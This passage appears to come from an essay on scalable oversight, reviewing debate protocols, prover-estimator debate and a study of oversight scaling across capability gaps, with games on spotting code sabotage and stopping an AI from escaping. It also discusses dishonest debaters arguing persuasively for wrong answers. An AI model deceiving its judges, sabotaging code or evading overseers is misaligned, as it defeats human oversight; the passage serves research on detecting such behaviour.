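An explanation can be unusable to the judge even when the expert understands perfectly what the judge knows. Barnes and Christiano suggest that an expert can be justifiably confident of an answer without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check at every step. The expert's reasoning is short because it uses concepts that the expert may trust from long experience. If the judge trusts long arguments, they will therefore accept some false ones, and otherwise they will reject some honest ones.

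Barnes and Christiano did find a fix for ambiguity, a more ordinary failure of explanation. They save a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. This stops a debater from exploiting vague wording, but it doesn't help anyone find a flaw that even the debater can't locate.

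### Putting the burden on the side that makes the argument

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem by changing the opponent's task. One system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only gives the probability that each claim is true and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover must then pick a claim and say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

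In the RSA example, the estimator could give each of the two claims a probability of 50%, which is too low to support the conclusion that the number is prime. To win, the prover would have to know which claim deserves a higher probability, but it is no better at factoring than its opponent.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a form of soundness: on average, an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover without using much more computing power. They also prove a form of completeness, but only for arguments that are stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't have a large effect on the conclusion. (The version of July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem, which came from an earlier definition of stability.)

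Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps, all of which must be true. If each step is 99.9% likely, the whole argument is 90% likely to hold, but if each is 99% likely, that falls to 37%. No judge can reliably tell 99% from 99.9%, so this argument is unstable, and the protocol would reject it even if every step were true. Using many overlapping tests to show that a program works is more stable, because no single test has to be decisive.

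The protocol therefore gives up some correct answers to keep out incorrect ones. An honest prover can avoid this loss by finding at least one stable way to argue for its answer, and training would reward it for doing so. But for some true claims, the prover may be unable to find a stable argument. The proof also concerns idealised players, and does not establish how well language models would estimate the probabilities.

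### Larger capability gaps

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows between the overseer and the system it oversees. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or catch an opponent. They used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, as a measure of its general ability, and fitted lines relating this rating to skill at each game.

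| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

At this gap, debate is estimated to be barely better than guessing. It looks much safer than the other games, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, while random play in the other games almost never succeeds. The estimates also allow for oversight in several stages, where each model checks a slightly stronger one and every stage has to succeed, so they are not direct measurements of one weak judge facing one strong debater.

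The direct results are less discouraging. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges were more accurate, while the debaters' general ability made almost no difference to judges' accuracy. This is evidence, though not conclusive, against more capable debaters leaving judges more confused. More capable debaters could argue more clearly for correct answers but also more persuasively for incorrect ones, and the two effects could cancel out.

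### What a designer should measure

A single accuracy figure doesn't show that kind of cancellation. If half the answers are correct, a judge who accepts 95% of correct answers and 45% of incorrect ones has an accuracy of 75%. So does a judge who accepts 60% and 10%. The first judge might be acceptable for choosing research ideas that somebody will test anyway, but not for approving changes to a power station's software.

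Designers should therefore measure how often the judge accepts correct answers and how often it accepts incorrect ones, both before and after reading the explanation. The baseline matters because some judges, like Gemma 3 4B, do better without help. The incorrect answers should include the system's own mistakes as well as answers it was told to defend, since a system may argue differently for answers it judges correct.

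Researchers should repeat the test at several capability gaps, using the same problems each time. Otherwise, stronger explainers will tend to face harder problems, as they did in the research on reasoning traces. The size of the gap alone isn't enough to predict whether a critic will help a judge. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, the problem-solving gap was about nine percentage points for both the larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair, but the critic helped only the Qwen judge.

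These tests would need about 350 correct answers at each gap to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60% in the share of correct answers that a judge accepts. They would need a similar number of incorrect answers to detect a change of that size in b. Giving the same answers to judges at every gap would reduce these numbers somewhat.

The pattern of results would also help identify the cause. If the judge accepts fewer correct answers as the explainer becomes more capable, but accepts more once the explainer has information about the judge, the curse of knowledge is a plausible cause. If information about the judge makes no difference, the subject may be too hard or the judge may not be checking. If the judge instead accepts more incorrect answers, the explainer is becoming more persuasive.
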